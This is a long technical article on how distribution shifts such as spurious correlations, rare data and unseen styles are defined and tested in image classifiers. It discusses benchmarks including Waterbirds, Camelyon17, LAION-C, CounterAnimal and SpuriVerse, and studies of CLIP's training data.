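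A classifier that gets 60% of the new photographs right could be failing for any of these reasons. Accuracy by species isn't enough to identify the cause. If the classifier calls a bobcat a deer, the bobcat might be hard to see against unfamiliar trees, the training set might contain too few bobcats, or the classifier might associate forests with deer. The engineer would have to remove one possible cause at a time, for example by pasting the test animals onto familiar backgrounds, or by adding bobcat photographs from the old cameras to the training set.

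Habitat is also a partly useful cue, because species live in particular places and some of those associations will hold at a new camera. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* makes this point against earlier work, which usually assumed that a classifier needs only features that are stable across domains, such as the animal in the foreground. A network that ignored all of the surroundings might therefore do worse at both new and old cameras.

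### Three splits of the same images

Wiles and colleagues created all three shifts from these two datasets by changing which images went into training. They kept the official split for unseen data shift, made some hospitals or locations scarce for low-data drift, and tied some to particular labels for spurious correlation.

The same tissue images can serve as an example of any of the three shifts, depending on how the hospitals are split. Camelyon17's official split tests unseen data shift, but dividing the hospitals differently may test something else.

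Re-splitting still gives the experimenter less control than drawn shapes do. Hospitals differ in scanner, stain and patients all at once, and nobody can produce the same tumour in another hospital's colours to check which difference mattered. The images also come in clusters, since a camera trap often takes several photographs of one animal on one visit, and thousands of Camelyon17 images come from a single slide. Ten extra images from a scarce location could show one fox ten times, whereas ten blue shapes drawn by a program would differ in size, position and angle. The same N can therefore provide much less variety in wild data.

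### Naming the shifts in existing datasets

Yang and colleagues listed which of their four types of shift appear in each of 12 datasets. The table shows eight of the nine image datasets. MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and CXRMultisite are chest X-rays, and NICO++ contains photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings.

| Dataset | Largest group | Smallest group | Shifts listed by Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
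| Waterbirds | 3,498 (73.0%) | 56 (1.2%) | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
| CelebA | 71,629 (44.0%) | 1,387 (0.9%) | Spurious correlation, class imbalance |
| MetaShift | 789 (34.7%) | 196 (8.6%) | Spurious correlation |
| CXRMultisite | 299,089 (88.5%) | 574 (0.2%) | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
| CheXpert | 51,606 (30.9%) | 506 (0.3%) | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
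| MIMIC-CXR | 68,575 (22.6%) | 7,846 (2.6%) | Attribute imbalance |
| NICO++ | 811 (1.3%) | 0 | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance, attribute generalisation |
| Living17 | Not recorded | Not recorded | Attribute generalisation |

Waterbirds, the usual benchmark for spurious correlation, contains three shifts even though its makers assembled it by hand. Bird type is correlated with background, and both are imbalanced, since waterbirds make up 23% of the birds and land makes up 74% of the backgrounds. If all four groups were equally large, there would be about 1,199 waterbirds on land. With the two imbalances but no correlation, there would be about 825. The actual number is 56. The correlation accounts for most of the shortage, but the imbalances alone would shrink the group by almost a third.

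The attribute imbalance in Waterbirds also results from the other two shifts. Land backgrounds are common because most of the birds are landbirds, and 95% of landbirds appear on land. If the dataset had equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, and 95% of each still appeared on their matching background, land and water backgrounds would be equally common.

Datasets listed under the same type of shift can differ in how strong that shift is. MetaShift and CXRMultisite both count as spurious correlation, but the largest group is four times the size of the smallest in MetaShift and about 520 times in CXRMultisite. The mild shift in MetaShift may be one reason the best method gained only 3.0 points there.

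The entries also depend on which attributes each dataset has labels for. Living17 has no attribute labels, so an engineer can't check whether its animals go with particular backgrounds, and the absence of "spurious correlation" from its row is weak evidence that there is none. The smallest group in NICO++ is empty, which shows only that at least one object never appears in a particular setting. That is enough for attribute generalisation as Yang and colleagues define it, because they define it separately for each label. Wiles and colleagues' definition requires the setting to be missing for every class, so under that definition NICO++ might instead be a case of new combinations of objects and settings.

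### Estimating the shift without attribute labels

Ye and colleagues offer a way to classify a dataset when nobody has recorded the attributes. They estimate diversity shift, which comes from features that occur in only one of the two sets, and correlation shift, which comes from features that occur in both but go with different labels. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw equal numbers of images from the training and test sets.
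2. Train a network to tell which set an image came from. One part of the network turns the image into a list of features, and another part guesses the set from those features and the image's label.
3. Estimate how densely the images from each set fill each region of the feature space. *Kernel density estimation* does this by placing a small smooth bump at the position of every image and adding up the bumps.
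4. Assign a region to diversity shift if the product of the two densities is close to zero, and to correlation shift otherwise.
5. Approximate the integrals in the two definitions by averaging over sampled points. The frequency of a label at a given point comes from Bayes' theorem, p(y | z) = p(y) p(z | y) / p(z), with a separate density estimate for each label.

The guessing game in step 2 serves to find features that differ between the two sets.

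Ye and colleagues used these estimates to sort datasets into two groups, on which they compared training methods. Camelyon17 and Terra Incognita were in the group dominated by diversity shift. Most datasets scored high on one measure and close to zero on the other. Ye and colleagues also found some correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a newer test set whose pictures look much the same to people, although networks score lower on it.

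The definitions of diversity shift and correlation shift make it hard for a dataset to score high on both, which limits what we can learn from the fact that most datasets have only one kind. Let t be the share of images, averaged over the two sets, whose features occur in both sets. Diversity shift is then 1 − t, and correlation shift can't exceed t because only shared features count towards it. The two therefore add up to at most 1.

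Suppose the network in step 2 can recognise every test photograph from its unfamiliar trees. No region of the feature space then contains images from both sets, so t is 0, diversity shift is 1 and correlation shift is 0. These scores would be the same whether or not deer were still correlated with forests at the new camera. The estimator can therefore miss a broken correlation in a dataset where everything looks new. This may affect Camelyon17, whose test hospital is the one that looked most distinctive.

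Ye and colleagues also assume that each label is equally common in the two sets, and suggest reweighting the images where it isn't. Reweighting works when bobcats rise from 1% to 30%, but not when a species is missing from one set. A very rare attribute value can also fall below the cut-off in step 4 and count as new. The estimates stayed similar when Ye and colleagues changed the network's architecture, so the doubts are more about what the two numbers mean than whether they can be reproduced.

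### Accuracy on the line

Researchers disagree more sharply about whether a held-out hospital or camera tests for shortcuts at all. The dispute began when *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reported that, across many models and datasets, models that were more accurate on new images from the training distribution (*in-distribution* accuracy) were also more accurate on shifted images (*out-of-distribution* accuracy). When the two accuracies were plotted against each other, the models lay close to a line. This pattern held on variants of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, as well as on satellite images and iWildCam. The correlation was weaker on Camelyon17.

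The line appears after a change of scale. The *probit* transform Φ⁻¹ turns an accuracy into the point on a standard normal distribution below which that share of the distribution lies, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. Accuracy is on the line if, for some slope a and a small ε, every model satisfies

|Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) − a × Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy)| ≤ ε.

With a = 2 and ε = 0, a model that scores 97.7% in distribution scores 84.1% on the shifted images, and one that scores 99.9% scores 93.9%. Both lose accuracy, but the line lets one predict from accuracy in distribution which model will do better on the shifted images.

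A model that uses the background as a shortcut gains accuracy in distribution but should lose accuracy where the background misleads. The models that gain most from shortcuts should therefore fall below the line, or the line should slope downwards. Many researchers took its upward slope as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon in practice.

### Whether the test punishes the shortcut

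Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that the pattern shows a fault in the benchmarks, whose spurious correlations change too little to harm a model that relies on them. They call such a benchmark *misspecified* and derive conditions under which a shift does reveal reliance on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition in words. The spurious correlation must reverse out of distribution or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

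Wang and colleagues' linear model of shortcuts shows why a small change is not enough. Suppose the defining property and the attribute are equally easy to separate (m₁ = m₂ = 1), and 95% of the training images follow the correlation. The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers with different weights τ on the attribute.

| Test images that follow the correlation | Ignores the attribute (τ = 0) | Half weight (τ = 0.5) | Full weight (τ = 1) |
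|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 84.1% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| 90% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| 50% | 84.1% | 79.1% | 71.1% |
| 5% | 84.1% | 68.5% | 52.1% |

When the correlation weakens from 95% to 90%, both classifiers that use the attribute still beat the one that ignores it, so a benchmark with that shift would reward the shortcut. The classifier that gives the attribute full weight falls behind only when fewer than about 81% of the test images follow the correlation.

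Data from a new hospital may well contain the same spurious correlation as the training data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this research, describes a set of lung images in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube inserted as treatment. A classifier can learn to look for the tube, and would then miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Other hospitals presumably use chest tubes too, so the classifier could still score well in a test there.

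Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets, including image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They recommend prioritizing benchmarks that don't, and suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the correlations. They also warn against averaging results over datasets, as DomainBed does in an average that includes Colored MNIST.

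If they are right, the specialised methods that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested hardly improved on ERM because removing shortcuts can't help much where shortcuts do no harm. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests a different reason. In Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, the misleading signal is simple and changes strongly, which favours methods that compare groups or domains. In DomainBed's other datasets, the shifts are subtler and involve many features at once, so the methods could fail to isolate a harmful correlation even if one exists, which would also produce small gains over ERM.

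One result in the same paper makes it harder to separate the effect of a misleading cue from that of a shortage of data. On a version of Colored MNIST with 500 training images, ERM scored 69.0% out of distribution, against 82.0% for a network given grey digits. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90.0% and 93.0%. More data from the same correlated source narrowed the gap from 13 points to three.

Using the line to test benchmarks has two difficulties. The first is that the pattern depends on which models a researcher compares. In the linear model with half of the test images following the correlation, a classifier that gives the attribute full weight scores 90.0% in distribution and 71.1% out of it. A second classifier that also gives the attribute full weight, but extracts the defining property more clearly (m₁ = 4 instead of 1), scores 98.3% and 94.9%. Both rely on the shortcut and lose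 accuracy under the shift, but the second is more accurate in both settings. A collection of models that differ mainly in general quality could therefore lie on a rising line even on a benchmark with a broken correlation.

Whether a benchmark is "misspecified" also depends on its purpose. A benchmark on which shortcuts do no harm can still show whether a network stays accurate on unfamiliar stains or a new style of drawing. The argument gives a good reason to stop treating a high score at a new hospital as evidence against shortcuts, but the score still measures how well the network handles unseen data shift.

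### Subsets on which better models do worse

An average over all the images from one hospital or camera can also hide a correlation that breaks down in only some of them. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such images with a method called *OODSelect*.

They trained hundreds or thousands of varied models on the training domains and recorded which test images each model got right. They then searched for a fixed-size set of test images on which the models' accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with their in-distribution accuracy. To make the search feasible, they initially let each image belong partly to the set and adjusted its degree of membership in small steps. They measured the correlation on models not used in the selection, to guard against a result that holds only for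 the models used to choose the images.

The table gives the largest subset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. VLCS combines photographs from four older datasets.

| Dataset | Test images | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital held out | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital held out | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
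| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On Terra Incognita, with one camera location held out, the correlation was 0.89 over all the test images and −0.77 on a selected 1,000 of them. Ye and colleagues classed this dataset as dominated by diversity shift, so the two methods disagree about it, as one would expect if new scenery keeps the estimator from detecting broken correlations. The small subset for PACS suggests that unfamiliar drawing styles involve fewer misleading cues. Neither of the two Camelyon17 hospitals is the official test hospital, which supplied only 85,054 images.

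Salaudeen and colleagues checked several simpler explanations. The correlation stayed strongly positive on randomly chosen subsets and, for many of the datasets, on the images least similar to the training images as measured with CLIP, a large pretrained network. It was near zero on the images that most models got wrong, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't produce the effect. The effect was weaker but remained when the models used for selection and those used for measurement came from different architecture families.

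These controls make it unlikely that the subsets arose by chance, but their size and cause remain uncertain. The search can enlarge a subset by adding images that nearly every model classifies correctly, because such images barely affect the correlation. For example, a thousand images on which better models do worse, combined with nine thousand that all models get right, form a subset of ten thousand with an inverse relationship. The shares in the table are therefore better read as upper limits on the share of images that a misleading cue affects.

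Wrong labels could also contribute. When an X-ray has the wrong one of two labels, a model matches the label only by making a mistake. A model that classifies 90% of lungs correctly will match about 10% of the wrong labels, while one that classifies 80% correctly will match about 20%, so the better model appears worse. Salaudeen and colleagues cite the images that most models get wrong as evidence against label noise, but those images include both wrong labels and hard cases. A search for an inverse relationship could pick out wrong labels with fewer hard cases mixed in.

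It is only partly clear what the selected images have in common. The X-ray subset differed from the whole test set in sex, race, the presence of support devices and one category of pleural disease, but that category rose only from 61% to 68%. At the held-out camera location, the selected photographs included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the rejected ones showed bobcats in the centre of the frame by day. Daylight may be a misleading cue here, but infrared pictures may also be rare in the training data, in which case low-data drift would be part of the problem. Automatic descriptions of the subsets included phrases such as "frost" and "motion blur", but Salaudeen and colleagues did not find these descriptions reliable.

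A more basic objection, which they also discuss, is that a correlation that holds on average at test isn't spurious. If most patients with a collapsed lung have a chest tube at every hospital, looking for the tube reduces total errors. They answer that naturally collected data can carry the same bias into both training and test sets, so the average hides the harm to patients who are misclassified because of the cue. The two sides largely agree on the facts and differ on whether to count errors overall or by group. The abstract in the conference proceedings also makes a more cautious claim than the preprint, that the line "can be" rather than "is often" a product of averaging.

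### Skin lesions, where one shift weakens another

Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023) found in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* that the effects of correlation and diversity shifts don't simply add up, which makes the difficulty of separating them matter more. They first studied datasets in which they could control both shifts, then skin-cancer images, using test sets from other sources and annotations of possible misleading cues. Photographs of skin lesions often contain rulers, ink marks, hair or dark corners, which can correlate with a diagnosis in one collection but not in another.

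Their models picked up such correlations even when the bias in training was weak, so several cues too faint to notice individually could add up. The models learned robust features under both strong and weak bias, but used the misleading features when a test image contained them. This agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, in which the network recognised the birds well once the background was removed.

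Surprisingly, diversity shift could reduce the reliance on spurious correlations, though one might expect a network to rely more on a ruler when the lesion looks unfamiliar. This may be because the cue changes too. A ruler from another clinic may have different markings or appear in a different corner of the image, and a network that learned one kind of ruler might not respond to it.

If so, a biased classifier could make fewer shortcut errors at a new clinic than on counterexamples from its own clinic, because the new clinic's rulers would not trigger the shortcut. To test this, an engineer would need images of each diagnosis from both clinics, with and without rulers.

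## Testing models pretrained on web images

All three definitions compare the test distribution with the training distribution, so researchers need to know something about the training images to apply them. For many models, outsiders know very little about those images. OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021 and keeps the 400 million captioned pictures it was trained on private. CLIP has an image network and a text network, which are trained to produce similar outputs for a picture and its caption. To classify a picture, an engineer writes one caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the caption that matches best. This is called *zero-shot* classification because it uses no training images for the task itself. Researchers who want to inspect the training data can retrain CLIP on LAION-400M, a public collection of about the same size.

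A benchmark for a model pretrained on web images often controls only the test pictures. Removing the blue figures from a set of coloured shapes does not affect CLIP if CLIP never trains on that set. The same applies to the zero-shot tests by Jeon and colleagues, in which CLIP, GPT-4o and four other pretrained models did well on simple images and much worse on complex real ones. Those scores show which pictures are hard for the models, but not how the models respond to a shift in their training data.

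### Removing the pictures that resemble the test

Unseen data shift requires an attribute value that never occurs in training, but a web collection contains almost everything. ImageNet-Sketch, for example, consists of drawings of ImageNet's objects and was a test of unseen style for networks trained on ImageNet's photographs. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2023) reports that LAION-400M contains near duplicates of 3.1% of these drawings, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set.

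The similarity of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their CLIP features, which is 1 for identical pictures. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose closest LAION picture had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate in LAION. CLIP may do well on sketches because it has seen nearly the same ones, but unusual sketches may also be harder for other reasons.

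To separate the two explanations, Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP without the similar pictures. They started with about 200 million deduplicated LAION images and added ImageNet's training set. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet picture and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch. If the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION picture above 0.6. By this measure, CLIP's new training set had no pictures closer to the test sketches than ImageNet's did.

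Removing the close matches took out 8.3 million pictures, about 4% of the total, and lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would score roughly 14%. The close matches therefore account for only about five points of CLIP's 36-point lead.

However, deleting the closest matches to a sketch of a dog leaves many sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that CLIP might combine what it has learned about sketches with what it has learned about dogs. In the terms used for coloured shapes, their experiment is closer to testing a new combination than a missing attribute value. They say a real test would need a classifier that recognises the whole style, and they doubt that anyone could clearly define its boundary.

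### Removing a whole style

A year later, several of the same researchers built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They divided pictures by texture. *Natural* images have fine texture, as photographs and realistic computer graphics do, while *renditions* have flat or simplified texture, as most sketches, paintings and clip art do. The researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand, with a third category for ambiguous ones, and trained networks to sort the rest.

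Renditions make up at least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION collection. They also make up at least 6.4% of a version from the 2023 study that excludes close matches to six test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch, so CLIP still had millions of renditions to learn from.

The researchers also used the new classifiers to build a training set of 57 million natural images. The table compares a CLIP model trained on this set with models trained on two other sets of the same size. The researchers cleaned the test sets with the classifiers too, because several tests meant to cover one style contained pictures in the other.

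| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP trained without renditions loses more than half of its accuracy on them but none on natural images. The random sample also contains many ambiguous pictures that the natural set lacks, but the middle row shows that the renditions make the difference. The loss was about the same with training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs didn't make up for the missing renditions.

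The two studies agree more than the second implies in claiming to directly challenge the first. CLIP's score depends little on near copies of the test images in its training data, and heavily on other images in the same style. Both results fit the idea that CLIP needs to see sketches during training, but not sketches of every kind of object.

Even so, the second experiment isn't quite an unseen data shift as Wiles and colleagues define it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues set their classifier so that about 98% of the images it labelled natural were natural. The remaining 2% of the 57 million is over a million images, some of which may be renditions, so performance could drop further if the training set had none. The training set also has only one broad style, while the definition requires at least two. Training on photographs and paintings and then testing on sketches would show whether CLIP can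 learn to ignore style in general.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

When the training images are private, researchers cannot retrain the model, but they can test it on images that are unlikely to be online. ImageNet-C no longer works for this, because blur, noise and compression damage are common in web pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) replaces these corruptions with six artificial distortions. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures that imitate its colours. Others cover parts of the object with stickers or geometric shapes, or replace its outlines with bent vertical lines.

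They offer three kinds of evidence that these distortions are rarer than those in ImageNet-C:

- Searching LAION for the ImageNet-C corruptions easily turned up similar pictures.
- Models scored lower on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes.
- The *Fréchet inception distance*, which compares the means and covariances of features in two image collections, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, against about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

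None of this measures how many mosaics or sticker-covered pictures LAION contains. The scores could also be lower because the distortions hide the objects. To check this, Li and colleagues further trained a large CLIP-based network on 336,000 distorted pictures.

| Distortion | Accuracy before this training | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
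| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The network scored 99.8% on undistorted pictures, and the distortions initially lowered its score by 43 points on average. Training on them recovered 30 of those points, about 70%. This suggests that most of the drop came from unfamiliarity with the distortions, but Li and colleagues think the network probably learned tricks specific to them.

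In a laboratory, 19 people classified the same kinds of pictures after viewing each for 2.5 seconds. The best models matched or beat the best person overall, although people did better on the strongest vertical lines. The newest commercial models in the comparison were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so these scores are out of date. The benchmark will also become less useful if copies of its pictures spread online, because later web collections will include them and an outsider may not be able to tell.

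### Accuracy and the frequency of a concept

To test for low-data drift, a researcher needs to know how often something occurs in the training data, and can count this if the collection is public. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly names of objects, occurred in five collections of 3 million to 400 million captioned pictures. It counted a picture only if the caption contained the name and an image-tagging network also detected the object, because CLIP can't learn the word "bobcat" from a picture of a bobcat captioned "my holiday". In 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M, and 36% in another collection, the caption and picture had no concept in common.

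They then compared each concept's frequency with CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on it. The table gives average accuracies for three of their ten CLIP models. CC-12M is a collection of 12 million captioned pictures.

| Pictures of the concept in training | CC-12M, ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M, ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None found | 16.5% | 47.4% | 60.4% |
| 1 to 10 | 25.6% | 46.4% | 58.9% |
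| 10 to 100 | 32.1% | 50.5% | 62.4% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 45.7% | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 57.1% | 65.0% | 76.7% |

The relation is roughly *log-linear*, which means that accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time the frequency is multiplied by a fixed number:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(frequency).

For the middle model, accuracy rises by 18.6 points over three tenfold steps, so b is about 6.2. Going from 100 pictures of a concept to 1,000 takes 900 more pictures and adds about 6.2 points. The next 6.2 points take 9,000 more pictures, and the 6.2 after that take 90,000. Reaching 100% accuracy along this line would take more than a billion pictures of a single concept, which is more than LAION-400M contains. The line must bend somewhere, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it helps explain why collecting more web pictures is a slow way to improve accuracy on rare concepts.

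The first row is the closest that these data come to N = 0. With CC-12M, accuracy is nine points higher for concepts with a few pictures found than for concepts with none. With LAION-400M it is slightly lower, although Udandarao and colleagues say that concepts with no pictures do significantly worse. The likely reason is that some concepts with no pictures found do have pictures in the collection. The counting method misses some, as they acknowledge, and a larger collection has more to miss. A count from a collection of this size can show that a concept is rare, but it can't reliably separate low-data drift from unseen data shift.

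Rare concepts could also be harder for reasons unrelated to their frequency. Udandarao and colleagues ruled out one such reason, similarity between pretraining and test pictures, by removing the 50 million LAION pictures most similar to a test set. Accuracy dropped, but the log-linear relation between concept frequency and accuracy remained. It also appeared in a collection of 30 million generated pictures with a different mix of concepts.

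*Let It Wag!* tests models on 290 of the rarest concepts, with a median of about 98 pictures each in LAION-400M. CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, but rarity may not explain the whole gap. Many of the concepts are particular birds or aircraft, such as Cassin's finch and the Airbus A310, which are easy to confuse with similar ones. To learn how much of the gap comes from rarity, an experimenter would have to add pictures of these concepts to the training set and retrain CLIP.

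Most of these concepts are also the labels, so the results describe rare classes rather than rare attribute values, such as night-time or grass backgrounds. To study rare attribute values, a researcher would have to count combinations, such as polar bears on grass. The same search could probably do this, but with more errors, because both the bear and the grass would have to appear in the tags.

Concept frequencies in the four collections used for CLIP correlate at 0.63 to 0.97, even though the collections differ greatly in size and filtering. An engineer using a model with private training data can therefore reasonably guess which objects were rare by counting them in LAION. The guess would be wrong wherever the company that trained the model had bought or generated extra pictures.

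### Finding the shortcuts of a web-trained model

The experimenter who builds Waterbirds knows its misleading cue because they put it there, but web-trained models have learned whatever associations exist online. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds and measured 88.3% accuracy for waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. The pasted birds may look odd, but that can't explain why a land background makes landbirds easier to classify and waterbirds harder. CLIP evidently uses the background, which it must have learned to do from its own training images.

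Waterbirds still tests only the cue that its makers chose. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue that most such datasets target shortcuts that ImageNet-trained networks learn, and so could make CLIP look more robust than it is. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, contains unedited photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. For each animal, one group of photographs shows it against a common background, such as a polar bear on snow, and another shows it against an unusual but plausible one, such as a polar bear on grass.

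Wang and colleagues found that CLIP models with different architectures and training data shared these shortcuts, which had little effect on ImageNet models. Larger models and better training data reduced the problem. But the comparison with ImageNet models depends on how the two groups of pictures were chosen. According to *Spurious Features Robustness* (2025), a set of reading notes on the paper, the common group contains backgrounds on which CLIP answers correctly, and the other group contains those on which it is likely to fail. If CLIP's mistakes influenced the choice of pictures, CLIP will lose more accuracy on them than a model whose mistakes played no part. The older datasets favoured CLIP because ImageNet models' mistakes influenced the choice of their pictures.

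The groups may also differ in more than their backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports gaps of more than five points for all the models it examines, and argues that reliance on the background can't be the only cause of these gaps. For instance, a bear on grass may be dirtier, farther away or partly hidden. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) avoids some of these differences by placing 33 kinds of object on the same set of backgrounds, including water, snow, forest and desert, but the resulting pictures are less natural.

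### Starting from the model's mistakes

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built the SpuriVerse benchmark without deciding beforehand which shortcuts to look for. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures and kept the 11,225 it got wrong. GPT-4o then selected 1,717 of these errors that might come from a misleading cue, and human annotators agreed with 194 of its selections.

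In one case, the question is about the weather, and the picture shows a person holding an umbrella in sunshine, which misleadingly suggests rain. For each case, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the misleading cue and one without. The image generator Stable Diffusion then produced ten pictures from each description. Yang and colleagues kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was 30 or more percentage points less accurate with the cue present.

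The table shows five of the 15 models they tested. Random guessing would score 40.7% on the original questions.

| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |

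These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are little guide to how the models of late 2026 would perform. Even for models of that time, the problem was smaller than the first column suggests. GPT-4o scores 15.3% because the original questions were all ones it had already got wrong. The other models weren't used to choose the questions, but several models can easily score below chance when a question has one very tempting wrong answer.

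The paired pictures are better evidence because the two sets are meant to differ only in the cue. But with only ten pictures per set, a gap can appear by chance. If a model is right 80% of the time on both sets and its answers are independent, it will show a gap of 30 points or more in the expected direction about 8% of the time. At least one of three independent models will do so about 22% of the time. Since 124 of the 194 cases (64%) passed, most of the passing cases probably involve a real effect, but some may not.

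SpuriVerse tests for distraction in general, not only for spurious correlations. In 37% of the cases, the misleading cue was the most prominent thing in the picture, such as a jumping figure in the centre when the question was about someone sitting in a corner. A model can make that mistake without having learned a correlation between the two. Nobody outside OpenAI can count how often umbrellas appear with rain in GPT-4o's training pictures, so outsiders can't directly check whether these effects come from correlations in the training data.

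Yang and colleagues also tried to correct the errors. Telling GPT-4o to watch for misleading cues raised its score on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9% in a separate run. They also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, further. Its accuracy on held-out cases rose from 35.2% to 45.6% after training on original pictures, and to 78.4% after training on generated ones. The held-out fifth of the cases contains only about 25 questions, so the first gain amounts to two or three questions, but the second is large. Yang and colleagues interpret the second gain as a sign that the model learned a general skill of ignoring distractions. A simpler possibility is that it learned to reject the obvious answer, which was always wrong in the training examples. That would also explain why its performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14%.

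### What access each test needs

How much a researcher can establish about each shift depends on their access to the model and its training images.

| Access | Unseen data shift | Low-data drift | Spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers only | Test values that are probably rare online | Estimate frequencies from a public collection | Change a cue and see whether the answers change |
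| Searchable training images | Look for examples of the value | Count its examples for each label | Count how often cue and label occur together |
| Retraining on selected images | Remove the value | Vary the number of examples | Add or remove counterexamples |

Reliance on a misleading cue is the easiest problem to test for without the training images, because it shows in the model's answers. An engineer can find that umbrellas change a model's answer about the weather, but needs the training images to show that a correlation in them is responsible. Testing for low-data drift requires at least an estimate of how often each value appears in the training images, and public collections may provide a usable one. Unseen data shift is the hardest to establish, because a single overlooked image would disprove the claim that a value is absent, and no search of hundreds of millions of images will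 catch everything.

Having a model's weights but not its training images helps mainly with studying shortcuts. *From What to How* (2025) looked for internal components of CLIP that contributed more than expected to confident predictions, and found over 220 failure cases. Some came from misleading visual cues, but others came from writing in the picture or ambiguous words such as "crane". *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) examined the weights without any pictures, used a language model to identify the parts that encode backgrounds or locations, and set those parts to zero before testing CLIP on Waterbirds.

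An experimenter can also regain control by training the model further on a small set of their own images. *SwordBench* (2026) uses CounterAnimal's images with common backgrounds for training and those with uncommon backgrounds for testing. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) pairs similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, and shows each against only one background in training, for example snow for one and grass for the other. The test set includes images of each animal against the other's background.

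This second design has no counterexamples, so pretraining may determine whether the model classifies images by the bird or the background. A high score could mean that pretraining produced good features for birds, or that the pretraining images included many ptarmigans on grass. Similarly, removing the blue hearts from a small training set doesn't make them new to a model pretrained on thousands of them from the web.

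Retraining from scratch avoids this problem but requires the original images or a substitute. Mayilvahanan and colleagues took several days to train each of their 2024 CLIP models on four or eight processors. If a commercial model's training images are private, only the company that built it could run the same experiment.
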